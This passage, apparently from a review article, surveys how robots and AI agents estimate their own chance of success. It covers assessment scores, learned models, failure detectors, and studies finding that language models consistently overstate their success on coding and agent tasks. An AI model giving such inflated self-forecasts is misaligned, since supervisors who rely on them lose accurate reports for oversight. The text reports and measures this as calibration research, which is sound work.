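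Even with a perfect model, the score can be ambiguous because it combines the chance of failure with the size of the loss. One truck might have a 90% chance of finishing at +100 and a 10% chance of finishing at −450. Another might have a 10% chance of +1,800 and a 90% chance of −100. Both have a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.33, although the first usually succeeds and the second usually fails. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest calculating scores for several thresholds, or giving more weight to large gains and losses.

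When a task can only succeed or fail, they recommend a simpler version called the Omega ratio, which divides the probability of success by the probability of failure. In the example above, it is 8/2 = 4 in the simulation and 5/5 = 1 with the ambush. An Omega ratio of 4 means an 80% chance of success, so a supervisor can check whether the forecasts are calibrated by counting how often such tasks succeed. She can't do this with a score of 0.33, because it doesn't correspond to a specific success rate.

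### Why one factor depends on another

The robot calculates its score for expected outcomes after translating the user's wishes into rewards, using a model to predict the effects of its actions, finding a policy with the solver, and simulating the results. An error at any stage carries through to the score. If the truck has misread its instructions, it may report high confidence in doing the wrong job. If its model leaves out ambushes, it may find an excellent policy for a world without them, and both working measures will give that policy high scores.

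Improving one factor can also worsen another. A more detailed model of the roads makes the predictions more realistic, but it has more states, so the solver needs more time to find a good policy. If the truck's computer can't provide that time, the score for model validity rises but the score for solver quality falls.

Israelsen and colleagues measure solver quality by comparing the robot's solver with a slower, more thorough "trusted" one. They calculate how far apart the two solvers' simulated rewards are, relative to the range of rewards the trusted solver obtains across many tasks. The score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two solvers do equally well.

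In one test on a road network with 13 intersections, the trusted solver looked nine steps ahead. A solver that looked ten steps ahead did as well, scoring 1.01, while one that looked three steps ahead scored 0.78. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and a ten-step solver scored only 0.43. The extra intersections made the ten-step solver inadequate, even though the rules of the task had not changed.

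Looking further ahead did not always help. On the larger network, a solver that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, higher than all those that looked between 4 and 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers in this second group looked far enough ahead to hesitate when there was danger, and so incurred penalties for time spent on the road.

A truck about to set out usually has no time to run the trusted solver. The researchers therefore trained neural networks on 341 randomly generated road networks to predict how well that solver would do. This gives the truck a standard for road networks it has never driven on. But the prediction comes from another learned model, which may be wrong about a road network very different from the 341 examples.

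### Building a new task from familiar actions

A robot often cannot obtain a full transition model, which records what each action does in every possible state. Just ten yes-or-no facts about a room give 1,024 possible states. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, reduce the problem by recording only the facts that matter for each basic action.

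When the robot pours, for example, the cup must be full at the start, the robot must hold it throughout, and the cup should be empty at the end. The robot records whether each pour had the intended effect, and keeps one set of records for all arrangements of the furniture. For a simple sequence of actions, it can multiply the success rates, as in the five-step soup example.

These records help with new tasks because the robot can reuse them in situations it has not met before. Frasca and Scheutz give the example of a robot that has learned to fetch a large gear from a workshop. If someone removes all the small gears, the robot has never seen the workshop in that state, but its estimate for fetching the large gear still applies.

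Multiplying the actions' chances of success assumes that any failed action ends the task, which may be too pessimistic. If the robot picks up a parts tray but doesn't raise its arm as intended, the task can still succeed as long as no later action requires a raised arm. A failure may also have no effect until later. If the tray slips out of the gripper, the robot can still drive to the next table, and the task fails only when it tries to put down a tray that it isn't holding. Frasca and Scheutz therefore simulate the whole sequence and track which conditions hold after each action. The simulation gives the chance of success, the expected duration and the point where the task is most likely to fail.

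The researchers tested the method on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, using a task from a 2019 robotics competition. The robot had to collect screws, gears and gearbox parts from tables around a small arena, put them in a tray and deliver it. It first practised fetching each object 25 times and assembling the full tray 25 times. The researchers then compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real ones for each of two tasks.

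The robot accurately predicted its success rate at fetching a large gear and correctly identified picking up the gear as the most likely point of failure. Its forecast of how long the task would take was also close, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.3. This measures how far a predicted distribution is from the actual one, with zero being a perfect match. The divergence was 4.9 for assembling the whole tray. The robot also failed at that task in a way it had not predicted, because its motion-planning software could not find a way for the arm to grasp the finished tray.

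These results are weaker evidence about first attempts than they may appear. The robot had already practised both tasks from beginning to end, in a fixed arena with good lighting and no obstacles. Fifteen real runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a robot succeeds in 12 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

A new task may also include a basic action that the robot has never performed. The earlier version of the method by Frasca and colleagues assumes a 50% chance of success for any such action. Suppose carrying soup consists of five familiar actions, each with a 95% success rate, and one new one, keeping the pan level. The five familiar actions alone would give a forecast of 77%, and the assumed 50% for the new one lowers it to 39%. The forecast would also be 39% if the new action were pressing a button, because the assumed chance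 doesn't depend on how hard the action is.

Their humanoid robot had a similar problem. It reported a 90% chance of completing a short dance, but the researchers had entered that number themselves. After one successful dance, the robot raised it to 91.7%, as if the original figure had come from five earlier attempts.

Frasca and colleagues also point out that this version records success rates without regard to the surroundings, so picking up an object counts the same on an empty table as on a cluttered one. The later method can separate the two cases only if clutter is one of the action's conditions. It also doesn't account for failures caused by anything outside those conditions. For example, if a lowered arm makes the robot bump into tables, the robot can't predict these collisions unless the designers have listed a raised arm as a condition for driving.

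### A learned model of an aircraft

Designers can train the model from data instead of writing it by hand. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, trained a neural network to predict how a small fixed-wing aircraft would move. They trained it on 40,000 simulated one-minute flights with random control movements. The aircraft used this model to plan a 60-second mission in which it tried to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible.

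The aircraft's planner chooses its actions as it flies, so it has no fixed policy to assess. The researchers instead ran the complete system, including its planner and learned model, 25 times in a flight simulator before each assessment. They did one set of runs for calm air and another for a steady wind of about 7 metres per second.

They also replaced the total reward with results that a supervisor would understand, such as the number of targets visited. Users often have no idea what a reward of +500 means, and designers may change the rewards simply to make the aircraft fly better. The researchers adapted the ratio to countable results as follows, where z is the result of a run and z* is the lowest acceptable result:

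ratio = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) for z ≥ z*, divided by Σ (z* − z) P(z) for z < z*

With the extra 1, a run that only just reaches the threshold still counts as a success. The method then converts the ratio into a score between −1 and 1, as before. The researchers propose giving supervisors a verbal label for the score, with confidence described as "very good" above 0.5 and "very bad" below −0.5.

| | Calm air | Steady wind |
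|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end, average (standard deviation) | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |
| Confidence in finishing with at least 40% battery | Very good | Very bad |
| Confidence in reaching a target within 20 s | Very good | Very good |
| Confidence in visiting at least 3 targets | Very good | Even chance |
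| Confidence in visiting at least 4 targets | Very bad | Very bad |

The number of targets visited shows how the wind affects confidence. On average the aircraft visited only half a target fewer in the wind, but its results ranged from none to four. In a hypothetical set of 25 runs with the same average and spread, the aircraft visits no targets once, one target twice, two targets nine times, three targets nine times and four targets four times. For a threshold of three targets, the top of the ratio is (9 × 1 + 4 × 2)/25 = 0.68 and the bottom is (1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 9 × 1)/25 = 0.64. The score is 0.03, or roughly an even chance.

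A supervisor could use such a report to decide whether to wait for calmer weather or accept fewer targets. But Conlon and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with a separate set of flights, real or simulated, so the study doesn't show whether the forecasts were calibrated. It shows that confidence falls when conditions get worse, which the researchers say is expected. The model also included the wind at its correct speed. If the weather report had been wrong, the aircraft would have simulated the mission in the wrong wind.

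The small number of simulated runs also limits the prediction. Even if all 25 runs in calm air had reached three targets, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The score would be 1, the highest possible, and the supervisor would read "very good". An 11% chance of missing a target may not matter on a survey flight, but an 11% chance of a crash would.

### Updating the forecast when the world changes

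A robot can correct some of these errors during the task by comparing its predictions with what its sensors detect. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) presents a method in which the robot repeats its assessment only when the two differ, because repeating it at every step would waste computing power.

The method uses the Surprise Index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the one the robot just made. Suppose a robot's model gives a 70% chance that the robot will detect no craters at the next step, 20% for one, 7% for two and 3% for three. If the robot detects one crater, the index is 7% + 3% = 10%. If it detects two, the index is 3%. The researchers set the limit at 5%, so the robot would carry on after detecting one crater but run new simulations after detecting two.

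Some of these new simulations will be unnecessary. In this example, even a robot with a perfect model would detect two or more craters at 10% of such steps. The extra simulations use some computing time but do no other harm. A lower limit would reduce false alarms, but the robot would also miss more real changes.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver supplies to one of three destinations on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust disturbed its sensors and movements. The robot had a correct map throughout one version, while in the other the obstacles moved after ten steps and the robot did not receive a new map. It attempted 100 deliveries in each version with each of three methods: choosing a destination at random, choosing the one with the highest confidence at the start, or reassessing after surprises and changing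 destination if necessary.

With a correct map, both kinds of self-assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved, reassessing led to significantly more deliveries than either of the other methods. In a second experiment, Conlon and colleagues added or removed all the obstacles during the journey. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier.

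These were favourable conditions for the method. The robot's model was an exact copy of the test world except for the changed obstacles. The researchers also chose the right things to monitor, namely the numbers of craters and dust zones within sensor range. The model already included craters, so the robot only had to discover that they had moved. A home robot that monitors the weight of the pan and the positions of the furniture would not register oil on the handle as a surprise until the pan began to slip.

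Reassessment also has to be fast enough to be useful. In the aircraft study, simulating the 25 flights took about 47 seconds on a laptop, nearly as long as the 60-second mission. Calculating the scores took less than a thousandth of a second. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait for a new forecast as a ground robot can, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

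## Can a robot judge a new task by its likeness to past ones?

A robot that has no good model of a task can still compare the task with situations in its memory. It finds the most similar ones and predicts that it will do about as well as it did in them. Its designers have to choose how to measure similarity, which brings back the reference class problem.

### Recognising a familiar place

Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, measure the similarity of camera images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. The robot calculates the distance d between the list for the present scene and the nearest list in its memory, and converts it into a probability that it knows the place:

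P(known) = exp(−d²/S²)

The constant S sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The researchers chose it using MIT Places, a large collection of photographs of different kinds of places, in which a scene's nearest neighbour is often a related place, such as a forest for a park. They set S so that the average distance between nearest neighbours gives a probability of 0.5. Doubling that distance makes d² four times as large, so the probability falls to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. At half the average distance, the probability is about 0.84.

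The researchers call this step calibration, but the value of 0.5 is only a convention for "related, but not the same".

If the probability is below a set threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in this place and stores the answer with the image. Otherwise, it reuses the answer stored with the nearest scene. A person therefore judges the robot's competence, and the robot only works out where that judgement still applies. A new robot has no stored answers, so it begins by asking.

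A second version of the method starts from written statements, such as "not competent in nature environments". The robot compares how the scene looks with many kinds of places, and compares the meaning of those places' names with the word "nature". It then estimates the probability that it is incompetent at about 0.5 for a park and near zero for a computer desk, even if it has never visited either.

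Burghouts and colleagues demonstrated the version without written statements on images a robot recorded while driving through an office building. Its task was to find people. In the first corridor it asked for feedback, and a person confirmed that it was competent, because people in corridors stand upright in plain view. It recognised the other corridors without asking. In a laboratory it asked again and learned that it was not competent, because desks and chairs hid people from view. On a second trip along the same route, it needed no help.

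This is a very limited test. It covers two kinds of room in one building, and the second trip repeats the first. Burghouts and colleagues report no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how often the robot would reuse an answer that was no longer correct.

Suppose a robot has learned that it can drive safely along a corridor, and someone then installs a glass door. The image hardly changes. If its distance from the remembered scene is 0.3 times the average distance between nearest neighbours, the robot calculates a 94% probability that it knows the place, and it drives into the glass. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because a new poster on the wall may change the image more than the door does. The network that describes the images was also trained to give similar descriptions to places of the same type, so its descriptions tend to leave out small differences between them.

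The soup is an even harder case for this method, because the kitchen is exactly the one the robot remembers and only the task has changed.

### Comparing assumptions instead of appearances

Cao and colleagues base similarity on the assumptions behind the robot's algorithms. Their method, assumption-alignment tracking, has five steps:

1. The designers list what each algorithm takes for granted. For example, a robot's mapping software may assume that the camera image is sharp, its route planner that nothing else moves, and its controller that the wheels turn at the expected speed.
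2. They write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each assumption while the robot runs. They add a few progress checkers, which measure such things as average speed and the share of the distance covered.
3. They run the robot under many conditions, including some that violate the assumptions, and record the check results and the time each run took.
4. During a new run, the robot finds the moments in this record with the most similar check results. For each one, it looks up the ratio between the time the robot still needed and the time its planner had allowed.
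5. It applies these ratios to its present plan and calculates how likely it is to finish before the deadline.

The last step uses a simple formula:

predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × ratio

Suppose the home robot is about to cross the kitchen. Its planner allows 60 seconds and the owner allows 120. The robot finds five similar past moments and gives more weight to the closer matches.

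| Past moment | Ratio | Predicted time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 66 s | 30% |
| B | 1.3 | 78 s | 25% |
| C | 1.5 | 90 s | 20% |
| D | 2.2 | 132 s | 15% |
| E | 3.0 | 180 s | 10% |

Moments A, B and C predict that the robot will finish in time, so the forecast is the sum of their weights, 75%.

This measure can treat places that look nothing alike as similar. For example, a blurred camera image may slow the robot by the same proportion in a short maze and a long one. But the record contains only earlier attempts at the same task under other conditions. If the home robot has carried only plates, its designers could add a checker for the assumption that the load keeps its shape. But that assumption held on every past run, so the record has no examples of what happens when it fails.

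Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots, and each test included conditions that were missing from the training runs.

| | Driving to a charger (simulated) | Crossing a grid maze (simulated) | Arranging nine blocks (real robot arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Arrive within 60 to 300 s, depending on the maze | Arrive within a set number of steps and collisions | Finish within 300 s |
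| Training runs | 82, in two mazes | 50 for each set of assumptions, with at most one wrong | 30 |
| Test runs | 82, in two other mazes | 50 for each set of assumptions, with two wrong | 30, with new starting layouts |

In the charger task, the robot took longer when its checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. In all three tests, the forecasts separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. They did this much earlier for the charger and the blocks, because an overhead camera showed the robot its whole workspace. The robot in the grid maze sensed only the squares next to it, so it had to move before it could check much.

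The forecasts went wrong when a violation was more severe than any in the record. Midway through a run, the researchers damaged a wheel of the simulated robot, making the robot pull to one side more than twice as strongly as in any training run. The robot drove in circles, and its checkers detected the violated assumptions, but it kept predicting success for a long time because its record contained only milder damage.

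### Assumptions that are not on the list

Designers would probably not think to put "there are no glass doors" on their list of assumptions. Cao and colleagues accept that a complete list may be impossible, but they argue that progress checkers can serve as a backup. If the robot is falling behind, something must be wrong, even if nobody listed the assumption that failed.

One of their tests supports this. For the first minute of a run, a person moved each block away just as the robot arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving objects did not work properly, and the forecast based on alignment checkers alone kept predicting success. But the forecast based on progress switched to predicting failure after 30 to 40 seconds.

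Progress checkers can help only once the robot has started, because before then there is no progress to measure. An estimate made beforehand has to rely on the alignment checkers, so it can still be wrong if an assumption is missing from the list. In the charger and block tests, progress checkers were also much worse than alignment checkers at telling successes from failures in the first half of a run.

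The method also takes a lot of work. For the charger task, the researchers wrote about 1,100 lines of code for the robot's own algorithms and more than 2,700 for the self-assessment. They suggest that developers of common robot software could list its assumptions and supply reusable checkers for them. The sensor checkers alone gave good forecasts, but the researchers caused failures only by disturbing the camera and the wheels, so this result may not hold for robots that fail for other reasons.

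### Forecasting whether a forecast is right

In their later paper on meta-assessment, Cao and colleagues trained a second model to estimate whether the original forecast of success or failure was correct. It uses four inputs:

- the average distance to the nearest past cases
- the original forecast's own probability
- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed

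Distance from past tasks is an input because a forecast based on tasks unlike the new one deserves less trust. The robot with the damaged wheel had no close match in its record, so this input could have lowered confidence in its forecast of success.

On the robot arm, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 24.4% to 2.6%. The curves that correct a forecast after the fact improved calibration by a similar amount but hardly affected discrimination. The AUROC was 0.774 for the original model, which had to distinguish successes from failures, and 0.948 for the second, which had to distinguish correct forecasts from incorrect ones, so the two scores measure different things.

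The benefit was smaller for the simulated drive to the charger, where the AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.939. The second model needs its own training data, and when the researchers gave these data to the original model instead, its AUROC reached 0.985. On the robot arm, the same extra data raised the original model's AUROC only to 0.886 and left a calibration gap of 17.1%.

Meta-assessment is also less useful before an attempt. The shares of time used and work completed are both zero at the start, so only the distance and the original probability can distinguish one task from another. In the charger task, versions of the second model with only one or two inputs scored between 0.57 and 0.88, depending on the inputs. Cao and colleagues add that the share of work completed can be hard to define for complex tasks.

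### Robots that learn the whole task

Assumption-alignment tracking requires designers to know what their algorithms assume. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and nobody has written down what it assumes. These models can attempt tasks they were not trained on, but according to *SAFE* (2025), their success rate drops from as high as 80 to 90% on familiar tasks to between 30 and 60% on new ones.

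Researchers have therefore built detectors trained to spot failures while such a robot is working. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed one called FAIL-Detect for robots that have learned a single task from human demonstrations. They trained it only on successful runs, because robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. At each moment, FAIL-Detect scores how much the situation differs from those in successful runs, and it raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

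The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set limits with a known error rate. From a sample of successful runs, it calculates a threshold that a new successful run will stay below with a chosen probability, say 95%. This guarantee holds only if the new run takes place under the same conditions as the sample.

Xu and colleagues measured FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. These averages use the scoring method that worked best in each setting, so a robot maker who had to choose one beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

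The researchers also changed the starting conditions on the real robots. They crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds set under the familiar conditions, the detector sometimes flagged most runs as failures, including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. They also tried a new threshold for each condition, but this requires successful runs under that condition, which a robot doesn't have before its first attempt.

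### Detecting failure on tasks the detector has never seen

*SAFE* describes a detector of the same name that looks for signs of failure common to many tasks, rather than simply flagging anything unfamiliar. It feeds the signals from the last layer of the robot's neural network into a small network of its own, which produces a failure score. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs of several tasks. In one simulated benchmark, the internal signals from failing runs clustered in the same region, whatever the task.

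To test the detector on new tasks, the researchers left some tasks out of its training. On a real robot arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They left out three tasks at random and repeated the test with five different selections. The simulated tests used three models and two sets of tasks. The table gives the AUROC for two versions of *SAFE* and for two simpler approaches that the researchers adapted to use the same internal signals.

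| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, judging each moment separately | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| *SAFE*, with a memory of earlier moments | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to the nearest past cases | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best score from FAIL-Detect | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

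In simulation, the best detector did almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. On the real arm, its score fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.5. FAIL-Detect, which was designed for one task at a time, scored close to chance.

The results on the real arm are better evidence about first attempts. In most of the simulated tests, developers had already trained the robot's model on the benchmark that included the "new" tasks, so these were new to the detector but not to the robot. On the real arm, the researchers used a published model and did not train it further for their 13 tasks. They suspect that failures were harder to detect on the real arm because the tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

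The thresholds also carried over poorly to new tasks. The researchers set them by conformal prediction on familiar tasks, but in three of the five tests, alarms on successful runs exceeded the chosen limit. Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't cover this case, since runs of a new task don't come from the same conditions as those used to set the threshold.

### Can a warning replace a forecast?

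A robot with a reliable alarm might not need an accurate forecast. The owner could let it lift the soup and rely on it to stop if something went wrong. Whether this is safe depends on how early the alarm comes.

In one simulated test, *SAFE* flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved, so these alarms were almost forecasts. But this test was one of the three with too many false alarms, and the robot's model had already been trained on the benchmark.

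The researchers also found that the detector often raised the alarm before the point in the video that a person later marked as the failure. If the robot froze or kept missing its grasp, the person was instructed to mark a failure only after it had been stuck for a few seconds or had tried several times. The detector's lead therefore depends partly on how long the person waited.

Other alarms come too late to prevent harm. Xu and colleagues matched alarms with camera images and found that one went off as an object slipped from the gripper and another as a robot dropped a hammer. They rightly took this as evidence that the detector responds to real failures. But if the robot were carrying a pan of hot soup, an alarm like these would go off only when the pan was already falling.

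Suppose the home robot would spill the soup on 20 of 100 trips. A detector raises an alarm on 14 of those trips and on 12 of the 80 that would have gone well. If every alarm comes in time and the robot can always stop safely, the number of spills falls from 20 to 6, but the robot also makes 12 needless stops. If half of the 14 correct alarms come after the pan has tipped, 13 spills remain. Counting only the failures a detector catches would hide this difference. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which combines two detectors that need no examples of failure, therefore proposes a measure that covers both accuracy and time to detection.

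The robot must also have a safe way to stop. An arm that is stacking blocks can freeze, and someone can put a fallen block back. For such tasks, a good alarm could provide most of the benefit of a forecast. But if a robot stops halfway across the kitchen with a full pan of hot soup, the owner has to take the pan from the gripper, perhaps with a toddler at her feet. With a forecast before the robot started, she could have carried the pan from the stove herself.

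## How well do language models predict their own success?

The simplest way for a supervisor to get a forecast from a language model is to describe the task and ask the model, before it starts, for its percentage chance of success. Researchers have begun to check these percentages against results. The main studies tested software agents and question-answering models, not physical robots.

### Forecasts before any work

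In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, without solving it, and warned that failing after a confident forecast would have serious consequences. They then had the model attempt each task separately. They switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

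Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve, an ability called discrimination. More capable models were not generally better forecasters. Claude was the only family in which overconfidence fell and discrimination tended to improve as the models became more capable, but most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

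*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with a much larger one, GLM-5.2. The models had to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, for example to configure a system or repair code. After reading only the task description, each model estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They then measured each model's success rate over up to 32 attempts at each task. This tests an estimate better than a single attempt, which can only succeed or fail. Each forecast in the table is the measured success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

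| | Easier benchmark: forecast | Actual | Overconfidence | Harder benchmark: forecast | Actual | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points | 63% | 22% | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points | 77% | 62% | 15 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. Their overconfidence therefore grew, though only by two or three points.

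On the easier benchmark, the models' forecasts ranged only from 77% to 86%, while their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On one task, which involved a web connection with login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This suggests that a forecast depends partly on how manageable a task looks, and too little on which model will attempt it. But the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did sometimes forecast a low chance of success on a task it usually failed. On another task it forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

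GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison. The best systems on the harder benchmark's public leaderboard reach 87%, and the study doesn't show how well those systems predict their own success.

### Betting on the forecast

An inflated forecast does harm only if someone acts on it. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model act on its own forecasts. The model played a software contractor and was offered nine programming tasks, one at a time. It could decline a task, or accept it and earn $1 if its code worked and lose $1 if it failed. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success. All earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

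The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none had solved, with small adjustments for the two newest models. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks in which each task was either solvable or unsolvable, so half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

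Every model kept forecasting a success rate above 50%, even when shown a record of frequent failures. Yet the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 began to make money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing throughout.

The successful models had become more selective, but only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Greater selectivity can raise earnings even when forecasts don't improve. For example, a hypothetical model gives itself a 95% chance of success on 40 contracts, of which it can solve 30, and a 75% chance on another 60, of which it can solve 20. With a cut-off of 50%, it accepts all 100 and earns nothing. With the same forecasts and a cut-off of 80%, it accepts only the first 40 and earns $20.

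Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. A cut-off of this kind matched nearly all decisions. The models also demanded more than a 50% chance, which means that they disliked losing $1 more than they liked winning $1. The size of the cut-off shows how much more. A model that starts with no money and accepts only above 70% must be indifferent at exactly 70%:

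0.7 × (value of winning $1) + 0.3 × (value of losing $1) = 0

If winning $1 has a value of 1, losing $1 has a value of about −2.3. The researchers repeated this calculation for each amount of money and found that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational decision-maker would. The models' choices were therefore roughly rational, but their estimates of their chance of success were too high. A model that accepts a contract because it estimates a 70% chance of success chooses sensibly if the estimate is right, but loses 20 cents on average if the real chance is 40%.

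The prompt asked for the forecast and then the decision in a single line, which weakens this evidence because the model may have chosen a decision to match the number it had just written. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark that includes 597 agent tasks combining several skills, reports a "knowing-doing gap" between what models know about their limits and how they act. It estimates that about 56% of such tasks fail silently unless something outside the model constrains it. An agent that acts on its forecast when asked for one may still ignore its limits when nobody asks.

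### Does starting the work help?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent forecasts its own success better once it has looked at the problem. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a real software project. The agent could use its tools up to 70 times and had to estimate its chance of success after each use. The researchers tested ten versions of OpenAI and Claude models, this time with hidden reasoning switched on for some.

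All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they would complete. This ability then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail. It recovered in several of them when the researchers asked them to review the finished work. But only four of the ten models were significantly better at making this distinction at the end than after the first step, and the models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

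Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes 107 lines of code in four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work, it could read the project's files but could not run or change anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, again only by reading. One version of the review prompt told it to look for faults before giving its estimate.

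| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, when told to look for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| The same, when told to look for faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

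The forecasts made before the work would be of little use to a supervisor. Gemini's averaged 99%, so almost any threshold would let every task through. The other two models ranked the tasks slightly better than chance, but even this is uncertain. Claude succeeded on only 27 of its 100 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

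For all three models, discrimination was slightly worse after the work than before it, even though the second agent had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the second agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact name that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading the finished code, which looked sensible but failed.

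The researchers also asked the models to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each attempt. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. By the three-quarter mark, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its actual success rate. A supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

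Claude's confidence fell here but rose in the earlier study. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent whether it would succeed, while Kaddour and colleagues told an observer to consider whether the approach was sound and to watch for signs of confusion. The direction of the change may depend on such details of the prompt, though the models and tasks also differed.

### Asking the model to look for faults

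Telling the reviewer to look for faults reduced overconfidence in all three models by 13 to 15 points. In one task, an agent tried to make a library catalogue return a new kind of identifier, but its change failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a small, tidy change and given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for faults noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

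A more critical prompt could also lower all of a model's estimates, which would improve the average without making the model better at telling successes from failures. To test for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for successful and failed work. For GPT, they fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt had simply lowered the estimates overall. For Claude, they fell by 8 and 16 points, and for Gemini by 5 and 18. These two models may have found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant. The more thorough review also cost more, at 52 cents per task instead of 23.

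Consulting several models does not protect against mistakes they all make. In 87% of cases, the three models made the same prediction before the work about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the fault-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Agreement was therefore still a poor reason for confidence, though disagreement between models could be a useful warning.

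### Correcting the average

If a model's estimates are always too high, someone could lower them all by the right amount. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT's estimates after the work, using a method called Platt scaling. It fits the S-shaped curve that earlier researchers had fitted to robots' forecasts:

corrected estimate = 1/(1 + e^(−(a × x + b)))

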